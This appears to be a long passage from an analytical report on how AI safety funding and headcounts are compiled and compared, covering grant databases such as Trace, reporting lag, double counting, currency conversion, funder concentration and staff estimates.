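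Joint programmes are harder to attribute to a single funder. AI Forge, which funds American university research on interpretability, control and robustness, is a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, and also involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A compiler who searched each agency's announcements separately could easily record the same award, worth about $1.5 million, twice.

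Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own grant schemes. According to its *Grants* page, its Challenge Fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their progress. Most of an award made in one year may therefore be paid out in the next. The institute has also selected 20 projects for grants on systemic risks from AI, but the page does not list the individual amounts. A compiler could look for them in universities' announcements or ask the institute.

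### How Trace combines the sources

Trace, Manifund's grants database, combines much of this material. At the end of August 2026, Manifund listed 25 sources for it. Two were only planned, and the other 23 had been updated between 24 and 28 August. They included the funders' databases described above, several sets of tax filings, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website and the donations of one individual, Jeff Kaufman. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government source, so Trace probably misses most public research grants.

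Automated copying keeps the database current with little effort, but it skews the data toward whatever is easiest to copy. Rice described the same problem with the Donations List Website, where some Gates Foundation grants came in a convenient format and the rest were difficult to process individually. Copying also brings in unrelated grants. Trace includes many animal welfare grants because Coefficient and EA Funds list them beside their AI grants, so users need to filter by the AI-assigned cause labels.

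Trace's code is public, and anyone can download the compiled data and reuse it without asking permission. Readers can correct entries through a form or send grant data in any format. By 1 November Trace had grown from $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and from just over 4,500 grants to more than 4,900. The increase includes both new grants and older ones that the builders had only just found, so the $0.7 billion does not measure how much funders gave in those two months.

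Trace also uses "recipient disclosures" as a source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2025), an announcement by a nonprofit research lab, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others as the lab's main supporters that year, but does not show how much each committed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own table lists $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. By checking funders' records in this way, a compiler can sometimes find all but one or two funders' shares of a combined figure.

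*Announcing Trace* defends the site's estimates for funders that publish nothing on the grounds that "guesses are more helpful than nothing", and the site mentions an essay called "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". For example, Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $47 million since it began, but individual grants make up only 9% of that. The fund's own description mentions more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants. The two descriptions may both be true, since "more than $30 million" could include $47 million, but they don't give much confidence in the exact figure.

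Even so, an estimate is better than a blank for someone totaling the field's funding, because a blank counts as zero, which is certainly wrong for this fund. An estimate is much less useful for someone who wants to know whether a particular project has enough money, since a lump sum doesn't show who received it. It is also weak evidence of a trend. Trace lists the fund's giving as $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, but both figures are guesses.

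At Vipul Naik's request, Trace warns that the data from his Donations List Website is preliminary and not fully vetted. The warning covers rows that give a named recipient, a date and an exact amount. These rows may be more likely to mislead than a clearly labeled estimate, because nothing about them prompts the reader to check. Each row should therefore include its source, the date it was last checked and whether the amount is an estimate. The downloadable file should include these fields too, because anyone can reuse Trace's data and might otherwise copy an estimate into another tracker as if it were a confirmed record.

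### Grants that funders do not publish

Some large funders publish so little that compilers have to piece together their giving from job advertisements, blog posts and recipients' announcements. This is what Manifund had found about five of them by 1 November 2026:

| Funder | What outsiders could find | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis | A job advertisement reporting more than $60 million "mobilized" so far in 2026 | Any total on its own website |
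| Longview | More than $75 million directed in 2025, across all causes | A published figure for AI alone |
| OpenAI Foundation | A statement in June 2026 that it was finalising over $130 million in "AI resilience" grants | The list of recipients |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors | An expected first-round total of about $45 million, and one recipient's announcement of $275,000 | The other recipients |
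| Schmidt Sciences | A second group of 21 AI safety projects | The total and the award date, though two universities' announcements point to early 2026 |

Other funders publish most of their grants but delay or omit some. Coefficient sometimes waits for a grantee to announce a grant first, and it may combine similar grants into one entry, which makes a count of grants too low even when the total amount is correct. In rare cases it omits a grant because publicity could endanger the grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective, especially when the work is politically or legally sensitive.

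Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, explained at greater length that even the date, amount and recipient of a grant can reveal tactics to people who oppose its goals. Publishing those details can also lead to harassment, or to misunderstandings that take a lot of work to correct. In such cases it planned to delay the entry until it had decided how to communicate about the grant. It also stopped writing in detail about every grant, partly because of the time involved. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a promising area for philanthropy had taken their author more than 70 hours, and they only outlined the reasoning.

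Small grants raise more personal concerns. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, a fund manager explains that some people were not applying because they did not want a public report. They might worry about future job prospects, or be asking for money for mental health support. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million, but 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million had asked to be left out of the public list. The list therefore omits about 12% of the money and, if each of these grantees had one grant, about 16% of the grants. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander (2025) mentions a few secret projects whose existence he did not have permission to share.

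Jeroen Willems (2022), in *The case for transparent spending*, proposed that organisations in the effective altruism movement publicly explain all spending above a threshold, such as $500,000, within a fixed time. He was responding to news that Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, had bought a manor house near Oxford for perhaps £15 million. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which was behind on publishing its grants. Under the proposal, others could point out mistakes, and people would not have to guess at the reasons for a surprising purchase. One commenter noted that the best public information about Effective Ventures was in its statutory filings, which were thorough but stopped in June 2021, about a year and a half before the comment.

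Willems also discussed drawbacks. A threshold might encourage grants just below it, and publicity might deter people by exposing them to bad-faith criticism. He had no good answer to the second objection. One donor to EA Funds feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes", and another asked whether the funds could publish the types of private grants without naming the recipients.

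That last idea would solve most of the problem for trackers. They mainly need to know how much money is missing, and can manage without the explanations of funders' decisions that much of the dispute is about. Bergal and colleagues' one sentence about 52 grantees and $1.41 million identifies nobody but lets a compiler add the missing amount to the total. Coefficient could do the same by publishing a yearly figure for its unpublished grants. If it withheld only one or two that year, it could combine several years so that nobody could guess which grants they were.

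### Correcting for late records

Reporting lag had a large effect on Open Philanthropy's records for 2021. The grants listed on its website came to less than its stated total for the year, and when asked why, the funder replied that it was still publishing that year's grants. Most of the missing grants were from the end of the year, and the site listed many more from January than from December. A monthly plot of the list would have shown funding falling sharply through the year, even if the funder had given the same amount each month.

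A technical fault can also leave recent grants out of a tracker. Soon after the launch of the EA Grants Database, one of Trace's rivals, a reader noticed that it had no Coefficient grants after September. Coefficient's page for its farm animal welfare fund listed later ones, and the developer fixed the fault. Before treating a recent gap as lag or a cut in funding, a compiler should check that the newest grants on the funder's page are also in the tracker.

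Real lag can be corrected if the compiler knows how quickly a funder has published in the past:

estimated total = amount recorded so far / share usually published by this point

In January, a hypothetical funder's database shows $114 million for the year that has just ended, an apparent fall of 24% from the $150 million it gave the year before. Copies of the database saved in previous Januaries show how much of each quarter's money the funder had usually published by then.

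| Quarter | Recorded so far | Share usually published by January | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $38 million | 95% | $40 million |
| April–June | $45 million | 90% | $50 million |
| July–September | $21 million | 70% | $30 million |
| October–December | $10 million | 25% | $40 million |
| Whole year | $114 million | | $160 million |

After correction, the fall becomes a rise of about 7%. But the result depends heavily on the last quarter, where the correction multiplies recorded grants by four. If the funder had sped up and already published 40% of that quarter's grants, the estimate for the quarter would be $25 million and the year's total $145 million, a fall of 3%. Giving therefore appears to have been roughly level, and whether it rose or fell will not be clear for some months.

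This correction assumes that the missing grants resemble those from earlier years, which is a poor assumption for Coefficient in 2026. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year, and no multiplier based on its past publishing would predict a single $160 million award. It is better to handle the largest grants separately, by leaving them out of both the recorded amounts and the historical shares, correcting the remainder, and then adding them one by one from announcements. Grants that a funder never publishes need a separate allowance, because old copies of the database do not contain them either.

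### Spending that is not a grant

AI companies' spending on their own safety teams doesn't appear in grant records. A tracker can estimate it by multiplying an estimated number of staff by a typical salary, as McAleese did, but this leaves out the computing power the researchers use, which can be very expensive. Staff who divide their time between safety and products make the estimate even less certain.

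Support that companies give to outsiders is easier to find, though it isn't always cash. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. It covers researchers' hours and the cost of using AI models, but also the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. A careful record would have separate fields for cash and for services the company supplies itself.

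Gifts of computing power can be much larger. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but the research groups cannot pay salaries with computing, and its value depends on the price NVIDIA puts on its own product. Trackers should list such gifts separately. Computing that a nonprofit buys with a grant needs no entry of its own, because the grant already includes it.

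Investment in companies is harder to trace. Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety organisations, makes grants and invests up to $5 million in a company, sometimes much more. It reports that the organisations it helped launch have raised a total of $500 million in further funding, but it doesn't break this down by year. Investors in a company also usually expect a profit, whether or not they care about safety.

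Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money, donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to avoid a financial interest in companies that their policy work could affect. According to the charity, Coefficient estimates that the shares could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total by the end of 2027. A database that records only grants would show a large gift to fight malaria and nothing for the AI company that received the investment. The investment belongs in an AI safety tracker if the company's work meets the inclusion rule, and the donated shares belong under global health.

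Government institutes spend money on their own staff and computing as well as on grants. A compiler has to look for the staff and computing costs in the parent department's budget and accounts, where the institute may not have its own line. If the institute's whole budget is available, the compiler should subtract its grants before adding the budget to a list that already includes them. The AI Security Institute sometimes gives researchers computing power as well as funding, and its budget may already include the cost of that computing.

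## Adding up the money and comparing published totals

In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A tally of the field's grants can correctly count this as $55 million in 2019 or as $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but the two methods show different growth over time. A genealogy of AI safety published on LessWrong in July 2026 shows money for AI governance rising from $1.5 million in 2020 to $18.4 million in 2023, about a twelvefold increase. Those figures include none of the CSET grant. Adding $11 million to each year changes the rise to one from $12.5 million to $29.4 million, a little more than double.

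### Which year the money belongs to

A pledge, the award that follows it and the work that award pays for can fall in different years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund awarded about $4 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025. A tracker that counts announcements shows the full amount in 2023 and nothing since, while one that counts awards shows nothing until 2024.

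Counting grants by award date shows how active funders are. Estimating how much research the field can pay for this year requires spreading each grant over the period of the work. The choice matters most for large grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes much of the yearly variation in Open Philanthropy's giving to awards such as its five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group. The full amount of that grant is counted in 2021.

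The sums are larger now. Besides its two-year grant to Redwood Research, Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Spreading both grants evenly over their terms moves about $80 million out of the 2026 total. But an even split is only a guess. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so it will probably spend less in the first year than in the third. If a tracker stores each grant's full amount and its start and end dates, readers can choose how to divide the money between years.

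How a source dates grants can even reverse a trend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own chart, as Manifund reports it, shows a rise from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024. The genealogy, which uses the fund's announcements, shows a fall from $42.3 million to $24 million. The two-year totals are closer, at $74 million and $66 million, so much of the reversal could come from assigning the same grants to different years.

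### Counting each dollar once

The simplest duplicates come from combining two lists of the same grants. Good Ventures has a public database of its grants, and the ones that Open Philanthropy recommended also appear in Open Philanthropy's database. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the two databases "almost totally redundant". Recipients' announcements cause the same problem. Adding the $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* to a total that already includes its funders' grants would count that money twice.

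Regranted money can be counted twice, and there are two good rules for avoiding this. Counting at the source includes the original donor's gift and leaves out what intermediaries pass on. Counting at the destination leaves out gifts to intermediaries and includes only what reaches the people doing the work. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million. Adding the two gives $9.77 million, but only $6.67 million reached projects. McAleese used the destination rule for these two funders, leaving Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund out of his chart.

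*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* followed the same rule in its 2017 estimate. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded an AI strategy centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute through the Future of Life Institute, and the paper listed the centre once, under Oxford. It also warned that some money may still have been counted twice because of the amount of regranting in the field.

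The two rules give slightly different totals because intermediaries keep some money and hold the rest for a while before passing it on. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asks donors to leave 5% for running costs. The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, and most of that is going to projects through Lightcone Commons. A dollar could therefore pass from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons to a researcher, and be counted in four funders' totals over several years. A tracker can use either rule but has to apply the same one to every transfer.

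Advisers can also cause double counting. Longview mostly recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, so the same money can appear in the totals of Longview, the donor and any pooled fund it passes through. Avoiding this requires recording in separate fields who owned the money, who chose the grant and who received it.

### Currencies and kinds of money

Exchange rates cause smaller errors. *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a page on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, shows that Open Philanthropy converted a grant of £245,895 to a training programme into $318,272 in July 2024, at $1.29 to the pound. Six months later it converted £845,790 for the same programme into $1,037,061, at $1.23. The genealogy uses $1.25 for every year. On the £100 million that the British government announced for its AI taskforce in 2023, the difference between the first two rates is almost $7 million.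 It is best to keep the original amount and convert it at the rate on the award date. A trend in one country's funding is easier to read in that country's currency. The training programme's grant grew by 244% in pounds but only 226% in dollars.

Mixing different kinds of money distorts totals more. A pledge may never turn into grants. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this happened, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website. Other pledges have conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million for arranging inspections between rival AI companies, but it awards nothing until somebody wins. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute too.

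An organisation's budget comes mostly from grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget of about $7.5 million a year indicates how much work the institute can do, but adding it to a list of grants counts its donors' money twice.

The genealogy records about $268 million of investment in five safety and security start-ups and sensibly keeps it separate from grants. It also notes that Palo Alto Networks bought one of the start-ups, Protect AI, for $634.5 million. That money went to Protect AI's previous owners, so it would be a mistake to count it as research funding.

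### A worked ledger

Here is an invented list of five entries for 2025, in millions. Every award starts in January, recipients spend at an even rate, and a pound is worth $1.25.

| Entry | Number as copied | Awards by original funders ($) | Money for work in 2025 ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation A awards a lab $6 million for 2025–2027 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Foundation A gives Fund B $1 million to regrant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
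| Fund B grants researchers $0.8 million for 2025 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A British agency awards a university £4 million for 2025–2028 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| An investor buys $5 million of shares in a start-up | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.8 | 12.0 | 4.05 |

The first total, 16.8, is meaningless because it mixes pounds with dollars, counts the regranted money twice and treats an investment as a gift. The other two totals are right. Original funders awarded $12 million in 2025, and $4.05 million was available for that year's work. The $5 million investment belongs in a separate total.

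The choice between the two correct totals greatly affects the trend. Suppose no funder makes a new award in 2026 and Fund B grants its remaining $0.2 million. Awards would fall from $12 million to zero, while money for work would fall only from $4.05 million to $3.45 million.

### Open Philanthropy in 2024

Published figures for what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024 run from $28 million to $168 million.

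The lowest total, $28 million, comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post from October 2024. It covers one programme in Open Philanthropy's public grants list, Potential Risks from Advanced AI, excluding policy grants and classifying the rest mostly by their names. Because the year was not over, the post also projects a full-year figure for grants outside evaluations, which is about a fifth higher. The same increase for all grants would raise the total to about $34 million. As a reader pointed out, the total also omits much of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical training and field-building, which came from a different programme. For instance, in May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.38 million for MATS, which trains safety researchers, and its *AI Safety Support* lists that grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks.

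Berger's figure of about $50 million, from March 2025, covers commitments to technical AI safety research projects in all of 2024. Late entries probably explain part of the gap. The October post found about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks, while Berger put spending on benchmarks for AI agents alone at roughly $25 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024, which may be the same total after rounding or revision.

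McAleese arrived at $63.6 million in January 2025, when he updated his overview with the year's grant data. He counted AI safety grants more generally, not just those for technical research. His examples from 2023 include general support for Epoch.

The largest figure, $168 million, is Coefficient Giving's own from September 2026 and covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. All of these numbers are defensible, and a donor interested only in laboratory research would be right to use $46 million or $50 million.

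Putting numbers from different series on the same chart can mislead readers. The genealogy's yearly series for Open Philanthropy peaks at $81.7 million in 2021 and ends with the October post's $28 million for 2024. According to its notes, the last figure comes from a different method, but a reader who looks only at the bars will see funding fall by two-thirds. If the last bar showed $168 million, it would be the tallest on the chart, but that comparison would also be unfair because the $168 million covers more kinds of work.

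The genealogy's comparison for the collapsed FTX Future Fund is even more misleading, because it sets a pledge for many causes against grants for one. It compares the roughly $160 million that the fund pledged with $18.7 million in named AI safety grants, and calls the gap a warning about promises. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the fund's grants across all causes at $132 million, so the shortfall was about 18%, not the 88% that the comparison implies. The AI safety total is also uncertain, since McAleese estimated $32 million in grants up to August 2022. Some recipients later had to return money, so none of these figures measures what grantees finally kept.

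### Two databases, $764 million and $2.8 billion

The genealogy lists $764 million in 79 entries. Trace opened a month later with $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants. Entries average $9.7 million in the genealogy and about $0.6 million in Trace, which suggests that the two list different kinds of things.

Many of the genealogy's entries are not individual grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million consists of yearly totals, and several government entries are budgets for whole programmes. For Open Philanthropy, the genealogy uses named grants, which add up to only $177 million, although its separate series of annual totals for the same funder comes to about $305 million. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving up to 2023 at $336 million. Adding the $168 million and $351 million that the funder now reports for 2024 and 2025 brings its total to about $855 million by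 the end of 2025, which is more than the genealogy's total for all funders.

Trace is a much better record of philanthropy, despite its estimates and unrelated grants, but it doesn't contain everything in the smaller list. The genealogy includes eight government bodies, while Manifund lists only one among Trace's sources. The difference of about $2 billion therefore doesn't measure how much the genealogy missed, and adding the two totals would count many grants twice.

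### Has government money overtaken philanthropy?

The genealogy claims that governments "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". Overall, it lists $415 million from philanthropic funders, $339 million from government bodies and $9 million from industry. Governments are ahead only in the recent years, where government entries dominate.

Most of those entries are multi-year budgets. Canada's $36.5 million runs over five years and Australia's $19.7 million over four, so together they provide about $12 million a year. Some of the money also comes from outside government. Britain's $159 million appears to include all of the Alignment Project, which foundations and AI companies also fund, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the US National Science Foundation's $20 million.

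Philanthropy, by contrast, is undercounted because the genealogy omits nearly all of its largest funder's recent commitments. The genealogy's last update added about $3.8 million in named Open Philanthropy grants for 2024, when the funder committed $168 million. It has no annual total for 2025, when the funder committed $351 million. The commitments for those two years total $519 million, well above the $339 million from all eight government bodies, even with every multi-year budget counted in full.

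The claim is more plausible for 2023 alone, when Britain's taskforce budget was worth $125 million and Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave roughly $93 million. But if the taskforce money lasted two years, as the British institute's later budget of about £50 million a year would suggest, the government figure falls to about $63 million and philanthropy is again the larger source.

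Government totals are probably too low, since the genealogy has no amounts for several programmes in the United States, Germany and India, and most university research on safety appears in no tracker. They would still have to rise by about $180 million to match Coefficient's two-year total, before counting any other donor. The figures do support the weaker claim that governments gave the field very little before 2023 and have been a substantial source of money since.

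### The funder bulletin, row by row

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* comes closest to providing a current total for the field. It doesn't print a total, but adding up its columns gives about $554 million for 2025 in the summer 2026 edition and about $566 million in the 1 November edition. Coefficient's share is 72% in both.

The 2025 column is fairly reliable because the year is over. Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two public lists, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million comes from published recommendations. The less reliable rows are small. For example, Manifund guesses $15 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and leaves Astralis blank, although Astralis raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table omits the Future of Life Institute's eight grants for 2025, worth $7.1 million.

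The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform, so those grants are counted in both rows. Manifund warns about such overlaps but says they should not change the overall picture. That is true for 2025, because removing the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund would lower the total by only $22 million, or 4%.

The 2026 column adds up to $1.85 billion and deserves much less trust.

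| Funder | Expected for 2026 | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | The funder's plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | An estimate, from $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June |
| Longview | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | The most it plans to give, across several causes |
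| Astralis | $100 million | A target; it had "mobilized" $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Recommendations from the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | The expected size of the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | An estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
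| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | A pledge of €50 million, divided over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $8 million | Ten months of donations, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Mostly its predecessor's remaining money |

About $720 million of this, nearly two-fifths, consists of targets and estimates for seven funders that publish few or no grants for the year. Manifund's own databases give different 2026 figures for one of them, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, with $25 million in Trace and $40 million in the bulletin. The last row also overlaps with Lightcone Commons, which is distributing most of the predecessor's money.

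Longview's row shows how easily such figures can change. In the summer edition, Manifund projected $350 million from Longview. A running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled the increase to estimate the full year. Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first, and that the running total rises only when Longview moves new money. By November Manifund had switched to the $200 million target, which lowered the column's total by $150 million although Longview had not cut any grants.

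Estimating a full year's total by scaling up part of a year is reasonable for BlueDot and Manifund, which make many small grants throughout the year. It doesn't work for a funder like Coefficient, which gives in bursts. Coefficient's commitments in August 2026 alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025, and multiplying them by twelve would give an absurd $4.2 billion.

Funders' forecasts can also be too low. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because its staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. Six months later it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, nearly three times the 2025 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million.

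### How fast funding has grown

Published totals for the whole field go back to 2014, though no single method covers the period.

| Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations focused on AI safety |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Estimated spending within effective altruism |
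| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese's total for grants by the main funders |
| 2025 | $566 million | The bulletin, November 2026 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | The bulletin's expected giving |

Comparing totals produced by different methods can be misleading. Open Philanthropy awarded $43.2 million for technical safety in 2017, about four times the forecast for the entire field. Most of that was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the forecast was for spending during the year, not awards.

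The table's fivefold rise between 2024 and 2025 overstates the growth, because McAleese's total includes only $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy and omits Longview and Macroscopic. A fairer comparison uses the four funders that appear in both lists, with Coefficient's own figures for its giving. Together, Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund gave about $187 million in 2024 and roughly twice that, $393 million, in 2025.

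Funding has grown since 2024 under every other choice as well. Coefficient's technical safety giving more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and its wider category doubled. Spreading grants over several years slows the growth but does not eliminate it. If every award is spread evenly over three years, starting with the year of the award, the money available for work still more than doubles, from $229 million in 2025 to $506 million in 2026. This calculation assumes that Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion in 2026 and that it committed as much in 2023 as in 2024.

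The evidence for long-run growth is even stronger. Even if only a fifth of the 2025 total paid for that year's work, the field would still have had more than 60 times as much money as in 2014.

The trend between 2021 and 2024 is much less clear. Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding peaked in 2021 according to the genealogy and in 2022 according to the October 2024 post, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew or shrank in 2024 depends on how its grants are dated. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that funding for longtermist causes, a wider category that includes AI safety, fell by 13% from 2022 to 2024. Funding may well have stagnated after FTX collapsed, but any precise rise or fall reported for those years depends mostly on the tracker's method.

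### Dependence on one funder

People usually cite Coefficient's 72% share of the bulletin's 2025 column as evidence that the field depends on one funder. The share changes little under other reasonable choices about what to count. Leaving out Coefficient's GCR Opportunities Fund, which may support work on other catastrophic risks, lowers it to 67%. Removing the three small rows that might repeat other funders' money raises it to 75%. Longview, the second-largest funder, moved about a seventh as much as Coefficient.

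Everyone else in the column gave $157 million, so trackers would have to find another $252 million from other sources to bring Coefficient's share down to half. Undiscovered donors are unlikely to account for that much, and the government programmes in the genealogy are also unlikely to once their budgets are spread over several years. AI companies' own safety teams might, since McAleese put their cost at about $32 million in 2023 (range $19–54 million) and they have grown since. It is therefore safe to say that Coefficient directed most of the philanthropic money in 2025, but it may not have paid for most AI safety work.

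The bulletin's figures imply that Coefficient's share will fall to 54% in 2026, largely because they include $720 million in targets and estimates. If only half of that money arrives, the share will be 67%, close to its 2025 level. The field may be about to become less dependent on Coefficient, but most of the grants that would show this are not yet public.

Most of the money Coefficient directs comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, but other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025. Its database used to leave out those donors' money. If it still does, the whole $409 million came from Good Ventures. If the database now includes their money, and $200 million of it went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share would be about $209 million, or 37% of the column's total. The field clearly relies on Coefficient's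 judgement, and its reliance on the couple's fortune is somewhere between heavy and overwhelming.

Counting funders by name can also make the field look more diverse than it is, because the same person may be paying for several of them. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn is paying for the other $34 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn offered it $10 million. If either man changed his mind about AI safety, at least two rows of the bulletin would shrink.

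## Estimating how many people work in the field

The usual figures for the size of the field are McAleese's headcounts of about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Both are sums of estimated FTEs across a list of organisations, so most of the possible errors are in the list and in the guess for each organisation.

### From a list to a total

For the 2022 count, McAleese relied most on web pages that name an organisation's researchers. He also asked people who worked there, collected authors' names from publications and posts, and checked staff numbers on LinkedIn. He gave each organisation low, middle and high estimates. In 2025 he found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites himself. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn data and recent output before choosing a single number, which he described as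 an intuitive guess.

Research output is especially useful for estimating safety headcount at large companies, where safety staff are a small part of the workforce. For Google DeepMind, McAleese looked at its safety research agenda and publications, and tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

| | 2022 | September 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
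| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The non-technical growth rate is not credible, because McAleese counted more kinds of work in 2025 than in 2022. In 2022 he counted only researchers, and he removed two organisations after readers said they had no full-time researchers. The 2025 list also includes campaigners, such as 20 FTEs at Pause AI, and 50 FTEs at a regulator, the European AI Office. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, McAleese lowered his 2022 figure from 10 to 4 when a reader objected, then listed 25 in 2025. A researcher at the centre commented on the 2025 figure that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. That would make about 6 FTEs, so the centre's safety staff may have grown from 4 to 6 while the published figure rose sixfold.

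The 2022 technical figure includes people who belonged to no organisation on McAleese's list, but the 2025 figure has no row for them. McAleese first estimated their number from authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, but a reader pointed out that at least four of the year's eight top authors worked for organisations he had already counted. He then looked up everyone who had posted there in about six months and arrived at roughly 80 additional people, including academics, independent researchers and trainees. The 2025 list does include a number of university research groups. Listed organisations therefore account for only about 220 of the 300 technical researchers in 2022, but for all 600 in 2025.

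### Checking the 2025 table

The technical table in the EA Forum version has 70 rows and a printed total of 645 FTEs, including 620 at organisations still active in 2025. The rows add up to 649, a harmless error. The duplicate entry for Apart Research matters more, because one row lists 10 FTEs and the other lists 40, as many as Anthropic's entry. When a reader asked whether the larger number included volunteers at Apart's hackathons, McAleese replied that the second row was a mistake. The LessWrong version has a lower active total of 604.

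Readers who knew particular organisations suggested other corrections.

| Entry | Listed FTEs | Suggested correction | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 and 40 | Keep one row | −10 or −40 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | About 18 | +8 |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff | 30 | More than 40 | At least +10 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | About a quarter of that | −19 |

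If DeepMind's correction is taken as 10, these changes nearly cancel out, lowering the total by 11 to 41 FTEs out of roughly 1,100. McAleese accepted that he may have set some non-technical figures too high and offered to reduce the Leverhulme one. He also said he could be underestimating staff numbers at the AI companies, which were growing quickly.

A total can be fairly accurate even when most of its rows are not, because figures that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If every technical figure were typically wrong by half, and the errors were independent, the total would typically be wrong by only about 57 FTEs, or 9%. Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If McAleese had underestimated every technical organisation as badly as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the true technical figure would be about 1,080 instead of 600.

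The corrections hint that McAleese's technical total may be too low and his non-technical total too high. Insiders said that two technical entries were too low, and the Leverhulme researcher thought that the entries for other broad policy institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, were probably too high as well. But this is a handful of comments from people who chose to write in, and people have more reason to report an undercount of their own organisation than an overcount.

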